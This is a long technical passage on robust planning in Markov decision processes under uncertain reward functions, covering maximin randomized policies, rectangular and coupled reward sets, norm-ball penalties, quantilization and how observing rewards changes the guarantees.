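In the running example, every policy is optimal under the worst-case weights (3/4, 1/4), so training an agent on the weighted reward function may not produce the maximin mixture. Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because with slightly more weight on candidate 1 the only optimal policy is always to take b, and with slightly less it is always to take a.

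A single reward function can make a randomized policy tie for best, but it can never make it the only optimal policy. Under any reward function, a randomized policy's return is a weighted average of the returns of the deterministic policies it mixes, so if the mixture is optimal, each of those policies must be optimal too. By contrast, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that each stationary deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some reward function.

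Skalse and Abate mainly ask whether one reward function can rank all policies in the same order as the minimum does. They prove that this is possible only if one of the original reward functions gives the lowest return for every policy, in which case the others never matter. In the running example, the mixture has a higher worst-case return than both of the policies it mixes, but no single reward function can rank it above both. They care about the whole ranking because learning algorithms often fail to find the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward function also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

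*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol problem with the same flaw. An agent moves between a hub and two regions. From the hub it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or go back to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub. If it always chooses between its two available moves with a fair coin, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal. No fixed weighting of rewards for being in the three places can ensure that an agent learns to do this.

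Many algorithms adjust the weights during training, raising the weight of any requirement the agent fails to meet. In the patrol problem, this makes the agent switch between policies indefinitely, and the policy it has when training stops may be a bad one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the agent keep adjusting the weights after training, so that it spends the right proportion of time on each policy. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward is close to optimal if the adjustments are small.

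### Drawing once or at every visit

An agent that has to randomize can draw one deterministic policy at the start and follow it throughout, or it can draw an action each time it reaches a state where its policy is random. With suitable probabilities, the expected returns are the same either way, but the spread of outcomes can be very different.

In Grand-Clément's example with γ = 0.9, an agent that draws once earns either 10 or 0, with equal probability, whichever candidate is correct. An agent that draws at every step also earns 5 on average, but its lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel out, so the standard deviation falls from 5 to about 1.15. Someone who will run the agent only once would probably prefer that it draw at every step.

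The right probabilities for randomizing at every step may be wrong for randomizing once at the start. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to continue or end the run. At γ = 0.9, always continuing gives 10 discounted visits to the state, always stopping gives 1, and the coin-tossing policy gives 20/11, split evenly between the two actions. According to a formula from Denardo and colleagues, the probability of choosing an action at the start and always taking it should be the action's entry in the occupancy measure divided by the number of visits the agent would make if it always took that action. This gives (10/11)/10 = 1/11 for always continuing and (10/11)/1 = 10/11 for always stopping. An agent that tossed a fair coin once at the start would continue far too much. In the running example, the agent reaches state A at most once, so the probabilities are 3/4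 and 1/4 with either method.

Drawing a deterministic policy once, before the run, lets people inspect the policy the agent will follow. Under a stationary randomized policy, the agent may have to keep drawing actions at random throughout the run. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes a compromise, an optimal policy that randomizes only during a finite number of early steps and is stationary and deterministic afterwards.

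The spread of outcomes matters less to an agent that faces the same problem many times and cares about the total. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) recommends randomized decisions for this setting because any single action might do badly in the worst case. If a robot crosses the same building every night and randomly draws a new path each time, its total exposure to the cameras over a year will probably be close to the expected total.

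### Before or after the coin lands

Suppose the agent in the running example draws its policy at the start and gets "always take b". That policy has a worst-case return of 0.5, whereas always taking a would have guaranteed 1.5. One can reasonably ask how much a guarantee of 1.625 in expectation still matters to the agent after this draw.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, raises this objection with the example of a traveller choosing between a short trip with a tight connection and a longer, safer one. She knows only that the probability of a delay is between 20% and 70%, and she judges each option by its lowest expected utility over that range. Suppose the short trip is worth 1 if she makes the connection and 0 if she misses it. The long trip is worth 0.8 if she would have missed the connection, but only 0.2 if she would have made it, because she will be annoyed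 with herself. The lowest expected utility is then 0.3 for the short trip, 0.32 for the long trip and 0.46 for a fair coin toss between them. If the coin picks the short trip, her lowest expected utility drops to 0.3, and she wishes she had booked the long one. She would rather not have learned the result, and she would like to toss again. Zollman concludes that it is hard to justify a strict preference for randomizing without accepting awkward consequences like these.

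Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on when the adversary moves. Let d be the deterministic policy that the agent draws. If the adversary must choose r before the draw, the agent's guarantee is the minimum over r of E[V(d, r)]. If the adversary chooses r after seeing d, the guarantee is E[min over r of V(d, r)], which is never higher and can be much lower, as *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) explains in terms of losses. For the 3/4 mixture in the running example, the first guarantee is 1.625 and the second is (3/4) × 1.5 + (1/4) × 0.5 = 1.25. An average of worst-case returns cannot exceed the highest of them, so randomizing doesn't help against an adversary who sees the draw. In the example, the agent then does best by always taking a, which guarantees 1.5.

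A real opponent may or may not see the outcome of the randomization before acting. *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018) mentions security games, in which a defender protects a system from an attacker. Random patrols help against an attacker who knows only how often guards check each entrance, but not against one who can see where the guards are going that night.

If the adversary can react during the run, it also matters how often the agent randomizes. If the agent in Grand-Clément's example randomizes only once, an adversary who sees its first action knows all the others and can make every later reward zero. If it randomizes at every step, the adversary can't use past actions to predict the next one, and the agent still gets an average reward of 1/2 per step.

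When the uncertainty is about a person's existing preferences, or about sensors already in place, the agent's draw has no effect on which candidate is correct. Its expected return before the draw is 1.625 under both candidates. An agent that applies the criterion again after the draw will still want to change its plan, but no opponent has gained anything. The criterion also averages over chance events in the environment, such as the coin that sends the agent to A or B. Anyone who accepts that average but rejects averaging over the agent's own draws needs to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the agent could have chosen not to draw.

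Economists have had much the same dispute about bets. Suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that a bettor can remove the uncertainty by tossing a fair coin to choose a colour, since the bet then has an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that the timing is crucial. If the bettor tosses the coin before the uncertainty is resolved, the toss may protect them only until the coin lands, because after heads they have a bet on red at unknown odds.

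Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, treats both views as legitimate and combines them. In his model, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how far a person believes that randomizing removes the effects of uncertainty. The person gives weight δ to the worst case of the average and weight 1 − δ to the average of the worst cases. In the running example, taking a with a probability p of at least 3/4 is then worth

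δ(2 − p/2) + (1 − δ)(1/2 + p).

This decreases with p if δ is above 2/3 and increases with p if δ is below 2/3. Values of p below 3/4 are never best, so an agent with δ above 2/3 should use the 3/4 mixture, and one with δ below 2/3 should always take a. Partial doubt about whether randomizing helps therefore need not change the policy.

### When a deterministic policy is enough

Some planners cannot randomize even if they accept the argument for it. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke give several examples. Choosing between medical treatments at random could raise questions of liability. A self-driving car that behaves differently in identical situations is hard for pedestrians to predict and hard to certify as safe. In a supply chain, a state may represent a factory and an action its layout, which planners cannot practically change at random each day. These planners need the best deterministic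 policy, which can be much harder to compute than the best randomized one.

In other problems, a deterministic policy is optimal among all policies. If each state the agent can reach has only one optimal action under the worst-case weights, the maximin policy must take that action. This happens in the running example once the agent can take action c. With weights (0.7, 0.3), always taking a, b or c gives a weighted return of 1.65, 1.55 or 1.7, so optimizing this one reward function gives the maximin policy, which always takes c.

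A deterministic policy is maximin exactly when it forms a saddle point with some set of weights, meaning that neither the agent nor the adversary could do better by changing only its own choice. *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for deterministic optimal policies in a related game, where nature chooses probability distributions instead of reward functions.

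Sometimes the agent can get the effect of a random draw without making one. If it can divide an action, as an investor can put half her money in each of two funds, it gets the average of the two returns under every candidate. The environment may also supply the randomness. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that, in models where the state varies continuously and no single state has positive probability, every policy has the same returns as some deterministic stationary policy. For example, if the state in A included a temperature reading that did not affect the rewards, the agent could take a whenever the reading fell in the lower three quarters of its distribution and b otherwise.

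A deterministic policy that counts steps can sometimes do as well as a randomized one. In Grand-Clément's example with γ = 1/2, the agent can take the first action once and the second action at every later step. Its return is 1 under candidate 1 and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 under candidate 2, which is the maximin value. For γ below 1/2, the first step counts for more than all later steps combined, so no deterministic schedule can balance the two returns.

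Randomizing is also unnecessary when each reward can vary within its own interval independently of the others. Occupancy measures are never negative, so every policy gets its lowest return from the reward function that sets every reward to its lowest value. The agent can plan for that reward function alone, and a deterministic policy is optimal.

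## Infinite sets of reward functions and rectangularity

Many candidate sets are infinite. For example, if a user's answers have only narrowed each reward to an interval, every reward function within those intervals is still possible. The linear program for K candidates has one constraint per candidate, so it would need infinitely many constraints for such a set and can't be written out. The methods a planner can use instead depend on the shape of the set.

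### Convex hulls

The convex hull of R consists of all weighted averages of reward functions in R. If the agent never observes its rewards, replacing R by its convex hull leaves the maximin value unchanged. To see this, fix a policy with occupancy measure μ and take a weighted average r̄ = Σₖ wₖ rₖ of reward functions in R. Then

⟨μ, r̄⟩ = Σₖ wₖ ⟨μ, rₖ⟩,

which is an average of returns that the policy already gets under members of R, so it cannot be lower than all of them. Adding r̄ to the set therefore leaves every policy's worst-case return as it was.

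The argument holds only if μ is the same under every reward function. An agent that sees its rewards can react to them, so μ can vary with the reward function, and adding the averages to the set can then make the agent's problem harder.

When R was a finite list, the adversary could commit to a mixture of its reward functions, and these mixtures are exactly the reward functions in the convex hull of R. Allowing them made the order of moves irrelevant. Grand-Clément proves that the order is also irrelevant for any R that is convex, closed and bounded. The proof is short because the return is linear in μ for fixed r and linear in r for fixed μ, so a classical minimax theorem applies.

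A polytope is the convex hull of its corners, so a planner can also replace it with the list of corners and use the program for K candidates. This is practical only if there are few corners. For example, upper and lower bounds on 20 rewards take just 40 inequalities, but the box they define has 2²⁰ corners, more than a million.

### One linear program for a polytope

A planner can avoid listing the corners by working with the inequalities directly. Suppose R contains the reward functions that satisfy m linear inequalities, written Cr ≤ d, where C has one row per inequality and one column per state-action pair. Suppose also that R is not empty and that every policy has a finite worst-case return, as it must if R is bounded. For a fixed μ, the adversary solves

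minimize ⟨μ, r⟩ subject to Cr ≤ d.

The planner has to maximize the result over μ, and a maximum of minimums is not yet a linear program. To make it one, we turn the inner minimization into a maximization.

First, look for nonnegative multipliers y, one per inequality, that satisfy Cᵀy = −μ. For any such y and any r in R,

⟨μ, r⟩ = −⟨y, Cr⟩ ≥ −⟨y, d⟩,

because Cr ≤ d and y is nonnegative. Each y therefore proves a lower bound on the policy's return that holds throughout R. By strong duality, the best of these bounds equals the adversary's minimum. The planner can then choose μ and y together:

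maximize −⟨d, y⟩
subject to

- Cᵀy = −μ
- the flow constraints on μ
- μ ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions and an upper and a lower bound on each reward, this program has 30,000 variables and 11,000 equations. The list of corners would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries.

An example with one state and two actions shows what the multipliers do. Suppose the agent knows only that neither reward is negative and that the two add up to at least 1. Let y₁ and y₂ be the multipliers for r₁ ≥ 0 and r₂ ≥ 0, and y₃ the multiplier for r₁ + r₂ ≥ 1. The constraints become y₁ + y₃ = μ₁ and y₂ + y₃ = μ₂, and the objective is y₃. Since y₁ and y₂ cannot be negative, the largest possible y₃ is the smaller of μ₁ and μ₂. The optimal policy therefore takes each action half the time, which guarantees a return of at least 1/(2(1 − γ)). The answer is the same when the only candidates are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the corners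 of the set.

The dual of the whole program finds the reward function in R whose optimal policy has the lowest return. Solvers report this function as the multipliers on the constraints Cᵀy = −μ. It corresponds to the worst-case weights for a finite list. As in the finite case, a policy that is optimal for this one reward function need not be a maximin policy.

If R has curved boundaries, the same replacement often works but gives a convex program. Grand-Clément requires finitely many convex constraints and strong duality for linear objectives over R. Strong duality holds, for example, when some reward function satisfies every constraint strictly. Solvers can then approximate the optimum to any desired accuracy, although the exact answer may be irrational. If R is convex but has no convenient description, a routine that minimizes a linear function over R can be enough, since some iterative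 methods need nothing more.

### Rectangular sets

Much of the work on robust planning uses rectangular sets, which are more restrictive. R is sa-rectangular if each reward r(s, a) can take any value in its own set, whatever the other rewards are. It is s-rectangular if the list of rewards in each state can take any value in its own set Rₛ, whatever the rewards in other states are, but the rewards for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. The name comes from rectangles, which contain every combination of an allowed x-coordinate and an allowed y-coordinate.

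R is s-rectangular if and only if combining the rewards in some states from one reward function in R with the rewards in the remaining states from another always gives a reward function in R. The running example is not s-rectangular, because taking the rewards in B from candidate 2 and those in A from candidate 1 gives 0 in B, 0 for a and 1 for b, which is neither a candidate nor an average of the two.

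If each reward can vary independently within its own interval, the set of reward functions is sa-rectangular. The argument already given for this case applies to any sa-rectangular set. The adversary sets every reward to its lowest value, so the agent can solve an ordinary MDP with these lowest values as rewards.

Regan and Boutilier's questions about bounds on single rewards produce a set of this kind. The maximin policy depends only on the lower bounds, so an answer that only tightens an upper bound cannot change it. Minimax regret also depends on the upper bounds, which may be another reason to prefer it there.

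With an s-rectangular set, the worst rewards in a state depend on how the agent mixes its actions there. The optimal values satisfy

v(s) = max over π(·|s) of min over r in Rₛ of Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) ].

Each state defines a zero-sum game in which the agent picks action probabilities and the adversary picks a list of rewards. If Rₛ is a polytope, a small linear program solves the game. The planner can start from any guess at v, solve the game in every state, replace v with the results and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

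The resulting policy is optimal from every starting state, and an agent that replans later has no reason to abandon it. However, the policy may have to randomize in every state. If each state has two possible lists of rewards, the set contains 2^|S| reward functions, so the upper bound of K − 1 extra actions for K reward functions is too large to be useful.

Rectangularity also means that, in a discounted problem with a convex set, the adversary gains nothing from being able to choose new rewards at every visit to a state, which Xu and Mannor allow. They rely on a known result that both players in a stochastic game have optimal strategies that don't change over time. With a coupled set, an adversary that sees the current state and chooses again can use different candidate reward functions in different states.

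### The cost of ignoring the coupling

Suppose a planner treats the running example as sa-rectangular. The pointwise minimums are 0 in B, 0 for a and 1 for b, so the planner always takes b. That policy guarantees only 0.5, whereas always taking a guarantees 1.5 and the maximin policy guarantees 1.625. The planner rejects a because it assumes that a and B can both give 0 at once, but a gives 0 only under candidate 1 and B gives 0 only under candidate 2.

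Treating the set as s-rectangular does not help here. In state A, the rewards for a and b are either (0, 1) or (4, 1). An agent that takes a with probability p gets 1 − p in the worse case, so its best policy is again to always take b.

This mistake is easy to make because a natural way to program a robust planner is to run ordinary value iteration and insert a minimum over the candidates in each state. Gadot and colleagues prove that on a coupled set this recursion converges to the solution for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains R. The update in each state uses only the rewards possible in that state, so it ignores how rewards in different states are linked.

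Rectangularity became popular because coupling can make the problem intractable when transitions are uncertain, which mostly doesn't apply to rewards. Grand-Clément traces sa-rectangular sets to the first paper on robust MDPs, in 1973, and the term "s-rectangular" to 2013. Both concerned uncertain transitions. When only the rewards are uncertain, the linear program above handles a coupled polytope about as easily as a rectangular one, so a planner should assume independence only if the rewards really can all be bad together.

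### Exact algorithms for sa-rectangular sets

If the transition probabilities are also uncertain, pointwise minimums are not enough, because the worst transition depends on the values of the next states. In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (October 2026), Zhong and Ye study sa-rectangular problems in which linear constraints describe the possible rewards and transitions for each state-action pair. They construct a single linear program whose solutions give the exact optimal value and every optimal stationary policy. Earlier convex formulations only approximated the problem.

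The linear program encodes a complete run of robust policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between computing a policy's worst-case value and switching to better actions. The length of the run is bounded because every T updates permanently rule out at least one suboptimal action, where T is the smallest whole number for which γᵀ < (1 − γ)/2. The algorithm therefore needs at most T updates for each action beyond the first in each state. At γ = 0.9, T is 29, and a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions needs at most 261,000 updates. At γ = 0.99, T is 528. Since the linear program contains a copy of the variables for each update, its size is polynomial for a fixed γ but enormous in practice. Its main value is theoretical, and a planner would normally run policy iteration directly.

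Zhong and Ye also prove that policy iteration is strongly polynomial at a fixed discount factor for several common sets, including those that put an interval around each transition probability. Strongly polynomial means that the number of arithmetic operations depends on the size of the problem but not on how many digits the input numbers have.

The question is much harder for the whole class, even when only the rewards are uncertain. Suppose there is one state, one action and γ = 1/2, and the reward is ⟨c, x⟩/2, where x can be any point in a polytope. The return is twice the reward, so the worst-case return is the minimum of ⟨c, x⟩ over the polytope. There is only one policy, but finding that minimum can be as hard as solving any linear program. A strongly polynomial algorithm for the whole class would therefore give one for linear programming. Whether one exists for linear programming is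 on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of open problems.

Under s-rectangularity, a problem with rational data can have an irrational optimal value, so no linear program with rational coefficients can produce it. This cannot happen when the transitions are known and the reward set is a polytope, because the dualized program then has a rational solution.

### Norm balls

A planner who has one estimated reward function r₀ may want protection against any error up to a certain size. The natural set is a ball,

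R = { r : ‖r − r₀‖ₚ ≤ α },

where ‖x‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and ‖x‖∞ is the largest |xᵢ|. The radius α limits the error in the reward function as a whole, so for finite p the set is coupled. An adversary who spends more of the budget on one reward has less for the others.

Write r = r₀ + δ. The return is ⟨μ, r₀⟩ + ⟨μ, δ⟩, and the adversary controls only the second term. Let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality gives

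⟨μ, δ⟩ ≥ −‖μ‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ ≥ −α‖μ‖_q.

For p above 1, the adversary reaches this bound by choosing

δ(s, a) = −α (μ(s, a)/‖μ‖_q)^(q−1),

and for p = 1 it can spend the whole budget on the pair the agent visits most. The worst-case return is therefore

⟨μ, r₀⟩ − α‖μ‖_q.

The worst case over the infinite set reduces to a norm penalty on the occupancy measure. Norms are convex, so maximizing this expression subject to the flow constraints is a convex program.

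The effect of the penalty depends heavily on p. Suppose that an agent stays in one state forever and has two actions with estimated rewards 1 and 0.9, and that α = 0.5. The last column gives the return multiplied by 1 − γ, which is an average reward per step.

| Norm | Penalty | Probability of the first action | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | α times the largest entry of μ | 1/2 | 0.7 |
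| p = 2 | α times the Euclidean length of μ | 4/7 | 0.6 |
| p = ∞ | α times the sum of the entries of μ | 1 | 0.5 |

For p = ∞, the adversary can lower every reward by α. If runs never end, the entries of μ add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the penalty is the same for every policy and the agent behaves as it would if r₀ were certain. If runs can end, the penalty is proportional to their expected discounted length, so the agent may prefer shorter runs.

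For p = 2, the penalty is larger when the agent concentrates its visits on fewer state-action pairs. In the table's example, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.4 and the second by 0.3, which leaves both at 0.6. If the agent always took the first action, the adversary would use its whole budget on that action's reward and lower it to 0.5. In larger problems, the penalty can differ considerably between policies. At γ = 0.9, the occupancy measure of a policy that stays in one state and repeats one action has length 10, while that of a policy that divides its visits equally among 100 state-action pairs has length 1.

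Spreading visits helps because the error in each reward counts separately against the budget. The answer therefore depends on how the modeller divides up the problem. If someone splits an action into two identical copies, the agent can lower its penalty by alternating between them, even though its behaviour in the world is the same. Gadot and colleagues allow weighted norms, which help with the related problem that some rewards are known more accurately than others. A planner can give an accurately known reward a large weight, so that changing it uses more of the budget. The weights must be positive, because the adversary could lower a reward with zero weight without limit.

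A separate ball in each state gives a different penalty,

Σₛ αₛ μ(s) ‖π(·|s)‖_q,

where μ(s) is the discounted number of visits to s. This favours randomizing among the actions within a state, but the agent gains nothing by spreading its visits over more states with the same radius. The set is also much larger. With p = 2 and radius α in each of 10,000 states, the errors can add up to a total distance of 100α from r₀.

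### Frequency regularization

Gadot and colleagues call the penalty α‖μ‖_q frequency regularization and base a learning method on it. Value iteration is unsuitable because changing an action in one state changes how often the agent visits other states, and so changes the penalty there. They instead use a policy gradient, which improves the policy in small steps.

Each step first computes the current policy's occupancy measure and uses the formula for δ to find the worst-case reward function. The method then evaluates the policy as if that reward function were certain and takes an ordinary gradient step. The worst-case reward function changes with the policy, but this has no first-order effect on the return, because the reward function already minimizes the return for the current policy.

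For p strictly between 1 and infinity, they prove that the gap to the maximin value shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps, the same rate as for a known reward function. The proof assumes that the run can start in any state. Without this assumption, the search could stall because the agent might never reach a state where it needs to improve.

Their first experiment used randomly generated problems with 5, 10 or 15 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.99. They trained one policy against a single Euclidean ball and another against a separate ball in each state, for a range of radii. They then drew 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors and measured each policy's average return in the worst 5% of cases. The policy trained against the single ball did better and was less sensitive to the choice of radius. The settings list only one random seed, so the experiment illustrates that rectangularity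 can hurt performance but gives little evidence of how much it typically does.

The second experiment used two simulated control tasks with continuous states and actions. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, and in Ant, a four-legged robot must walk forward. Neural networks represented the policy and its values, and another learned function estimated how often the agent visited each state. The baselines were PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and domain randomization, which trains an agent on many altered versions of the reward.

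Both tasks had an extra penalty that applied within a certain range. In Mountain Car, it applied to accelerations of magnitude up to 1 during training, and the tests varied this limit from 0 to 2. In Ant, it applied within a distance of 1 from the centre line during training, and the tests varied this distance from 0 to 4. Training took 200,000 steps with α = 0.005 for Mountain Car and a million steps with α = 0.05 for Ant, with 10 random seeds each. When the test range was far from the training range, the regularized agents did better than both alternatives, even though domain randomization, unlike regularization, used altered rewards in training.

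The regularized agents also outperformed plain PPO under the original reward function, so PPO had not found the best policy for that reward. Some of the advantage may therefore come from easier training instead of robustness. Gadot and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularization improved average performance.

### Penalties bounded under a reference policy

A ball penalizes frequent visits even to states that people know well. With a set proposed in AI alignment, the penalty instead depends on how the agent's visits compare with those of a trusted reference policy. This set builds on quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015 for agents whose reward is reliable only in familiar situations. A quantilizer samples from the top-scoring fraction of the actions that, for example, a human might take, rather than always taking the action that scores highest.

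Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, applies the idea to MDPs. The agent knows a reward R(s) for each state, but the true reward is R(s) − ηP(s), where P is an unknown nonnegative penalty and η is a known scale. Let z_π(s) be the share of its discounted visits that a policy π makes to s. The only information about P is that its average under the reference policy σ is at most 1:

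Σₛ z_σ(s) P(s) ≤ 1.

If σ visits every state, the possible penalties form a simplex. One corner is zero everywhere, and each of the others puts a penalty of 1/z_σ(s) on a single state s. The adversary can always use one of these corners, so the agent's worst-case average reward is

Σₛ z_π(s) R(s) − η maxₛ z_π(s)/z_σ(s).

If an agent's share of time in some state is five times the reference policy's, it can lose at least 5η. If it copies the reference policy, it loses at most η. It must avoid any state the reference policy never visits, since the penalty there could be arbitrarily large. The infinite set thus reduces to one linear inequality per state, and Kosoy shows that a linear program finds an exact optimal policy in polynomial time.

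This is closely related to the ball with p = 1, which penalizes whichever state-action pair the agent visits most, but here the weights z_σ(s) turn the absolute frequency into a relative one. The guarantee is only as good as the reference policy. If people's usual behaviour already causes serious unmeasured harm, η has to be large to allow for it, and the agent can do little except imitate them.

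### Nominal against worst-case performance

A planner who has a nominal reward function r₀ may be unwilling to give up much return under it to improve the worst case. Xu and Mannor maximize

λ⟨μ, r₀⟩ + (1 − λ) min over r in R of ⟨μ, r⟩

for all λ between 0 and 1. They assume a separate polytope of rewards in each state and dualize the minimum in the way described above. The constraints of the resulting linear program do not involve λ, so a variant of the simplex method can follow the optimal solution from corner to corner as λ changes. A single pass finds a best policy for every λ. The number of steps can be exponential in theory, but Xu and Mannor say that the method works well in practice.

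The same program works for coupled polytopes if one reward function holds throughout the run. In the running example, let candidate 1 be the nominal reward function. For λ below 3/4, the agent should use the maximin policy, which returns 1.625 in both the nominal and the worst case. For λ above 3/4, it should always take b, which raises the nominal return to 2 but lowers the worst case to 0.5. At λ = 3/4, it can use either policy or any mixture of them. Each unit gained in nominal return therefore lowers the guaranteed return by three units.

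The weighted objective equals the worst-case return over the reward functions λr₀ + (1 − λ)r, with r in R. Raising λ is therefore equivalent to shrinking the candidate set towards the nominal reward function r₀. For a norm ball, only the radius changes, from α to (1 − λ)α.

In Xu and Mannor's machine-maintenance problem, the policy with the lowest nominal cost had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The policy with the lowest worst-case cost had a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68, so full robustness cut the worst case by about 12% and raised the nominal cost by about 12%. Xu and Mannor also simulated each policy 300 times, drawing running costs uniformly from their intervals. Policies with λ near 1 did well on average cost but worse on measures that gave large costs more weight, even though the nominal costs were exactly the true averages.

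## What the agent observes and when memory helps

A stationary policy can match any history-dependent one only because histories, as defined so far, include the agent's states and actions but not its rewards. What the agent observes therefore has the same distribution whichever candidate reward function is correct, and a single occupancy measure describes its behaviour under all of them. If the agent also observes its rewards, its occupancy measure can depend on which candidate is correct, and the proof that stationary policies suffice no longer holds.

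### One observed reward

In Grand-Clément's example with one state and two actions, each action earns 1 under a different candidate reward function and 0 under the other. An agent that cannot see its rewards can guarantee a discounted return of at most (1/2)/(1 − γ), or 5 at γ = 0.9. It achieves this by choosing between the actions with a fair coin at every step.

Now suppose that the agent sees each reward as it arrives. It tosses a coin for its first action only. If the reward is 1, it repeats that action forever, and if the reward is 0, it switches to the other one forever. Its return under either candidate is

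1/2 + γ + γ² + … = 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ),

which is 9.5 at γ = 0.9. An agent that knew the correct candidate from the start would get 10, so not knowing costs only half a unit. No policy can guarantee more than 9.5, because the agent has to choose its first action blind.

Randomizing also matters much less than before. An agent that always starts with the first action and then reacts to the reward still guarantees 9. In the running example, though, observation is useless because each run ends with its first reward, leaving no later decision to improve.

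### Averages are no longer harmless

Adding all weighted averages of the candidates to R is harmless if the agent never sees its rewards, but can cut the guarantee from 9.5 to 5 if it does.

The averages in this example give a reward of λ for the first action and 1 − λ for the second, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1/2, both actions give a reward of 1/2 at every step. The agent learns exactly which reward function it faces, but this doesn't help it because every policy returns 5.

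Grand-Clément proves that observing rewards never raises the maximin value when R is convex, closed and bounded. Such a set contains a reward function r* that minimizes the optimal return, and by the minimax theorem this minimum equals the maximin value. If r* is the true reward function, a policy that reacts to observed rewards can do no better than a policy chosen with r* known from the start. It therefore cannot guarantee more than the maximin value, which some stationary policy already guarantees.

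Drawing one of two candidates at random is different from averaging them, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin to choose candidate 1 or 2 and keeps that candidate for the whole run. Before the run, each action has an expected reward of 1/2, just as it does under the average. But the first reward the agent sees is 0 or 1 rather than 1/2, which reveals the candidate, so the agent's expected return is again 9.5. If the adversary instead tosses the coin at every step, past rewards don't help the agent predict the next one, and its expected return is again 5.

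| How the adversary sets the rewards | Best guarantee, rewards hidden | Best guarantee, rewards observed |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one candidate for the whole run | 5 | 9.5 |
| Draws one candidate at random for the whole run | 5 | 9.5 |
| Picks one weighted average for the whole run | 5 | 5 |
| Draws a new candidate at every step | 5 | 5 |

The equivalence McMahan and colleagues point out between drawing a cost function once and redrawing it at every step therefore also needs the no-observation assumption. For example, an intruder who could tell which camera the guard was watching would much prefer a guard who never switched cameras.

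Whether to include averages of reward functions in R is then a modelling decision that matters. An average of two sensor placements would be a half-strength sensor in each of two places, which the opponent cannot install. R should therefore exclude such averages if the robot can tell when a sensor sees it. If R is defined by separate bounds on each reward, or by a norm ball around an estimate, it is already convex, and observing the rewards cannot improve the guarantee.

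### What a maximin agent will pay to learn

Suppose the agent cannot see its rewards but can pay a fee before the run to learn the reward function. With only the two candidates, knowing the true one raises its guarantee from 5 to 10, so it should pay any fee below 5. If the averages are also possible, its guarantee is 5 with or without the information, because λ might be 1/2, so a maximin agent would refuse to pay any fee.

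It may not even bother with free information. Suppose all the averages are possible and the agent sees its rewards. It can toss a coin for its first action, work out λ from the reward, and take the better action from then on. This gives

1/2 + max(λ, 1 − λ) γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the learner's return is 5 if λ is 1/2 and 8.6 if λ is 0.9. An agent that ignores its rewards and chooses by coin toss at every step gets 5 for every λ. The learner never does worse and usually does much better, but both have a worst-case return of 5, so the maximin criterion ranks them equally. The theorem that a stationary policy suffices is correct here, but a planner who stops at the first maximin policy may lose a lot of return without improving the worst case.

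Minimax regret does distinguish the coin-tosser from the learner. The coin-tosser's largest regret is 5, when λ is 0 or 1, and the learner's is only 0.5. This seems to me a better argument for using regret in preference elicitation than the complaint that maximin is conservative.

Regan and Boutilier's procedure asks the user questions, and its sets of candidate reward functions are convex. An answer may raise the maximin value by ruling out bad candidates, but being able to ask cannot raise the planner's initial guarantee.

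### The true reward function as a hidden state

McMahan and colleagues describe a partially observable MDP for observed costs. Its full state is a pair (s, k), where s is the visible state and k is the correct candidate. The agent's actions change s but never k, and the rewards give information about k. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it reveals about k, even if its reward is low.

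Such problems are hard in general, but the difficulty of this one depends on the number of candidates and the noise in the rewards. If the rewards have no noise, the agent needs to remember only which candidates fit what it has seen. All the remaining candidates predict the same history so far, so the linear program still works, with one occupancy variable for each combination of state, action and list of remaining candidates. With two candidates, there are only three possible lists (both, just the first, just the second), so the program grows by a factor of three at most. With the 32 sensor placements in the laser-tag problem, there are more than four billion possible lists, although a robot might be able to reach only a few of those lists. If the rewards are noisy, the agent can seldom rule a candidate out, so it has to track how well each one explains the rewards so far, which can take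 a very large number of values.

McMahan and colleagues also describe a setting in which the agent learns between runs but not during them. It solves the same problem many times and chooses each policy using the cost functions from earlier runs. It aims for a total cost close to that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Planning each run is then no harder than before, and the opponent's cost functions need not come from a finite list.

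### Candidates with different transitions

An agent that never sees a reward can still learn from the states it visits if the candidates differ in their transition probabilities. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts at a junction. One action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and both states lead back to the junction. The agent knows the rewards but not which action leads where. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a fair coin at every visit to the junction and guarantees about 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin only once, then repeats the action if it reached the good state and switches if it didn't, guarantees about 4.29. This is not far below the 4.74 it could get if it knew from the start which action led to the good state.

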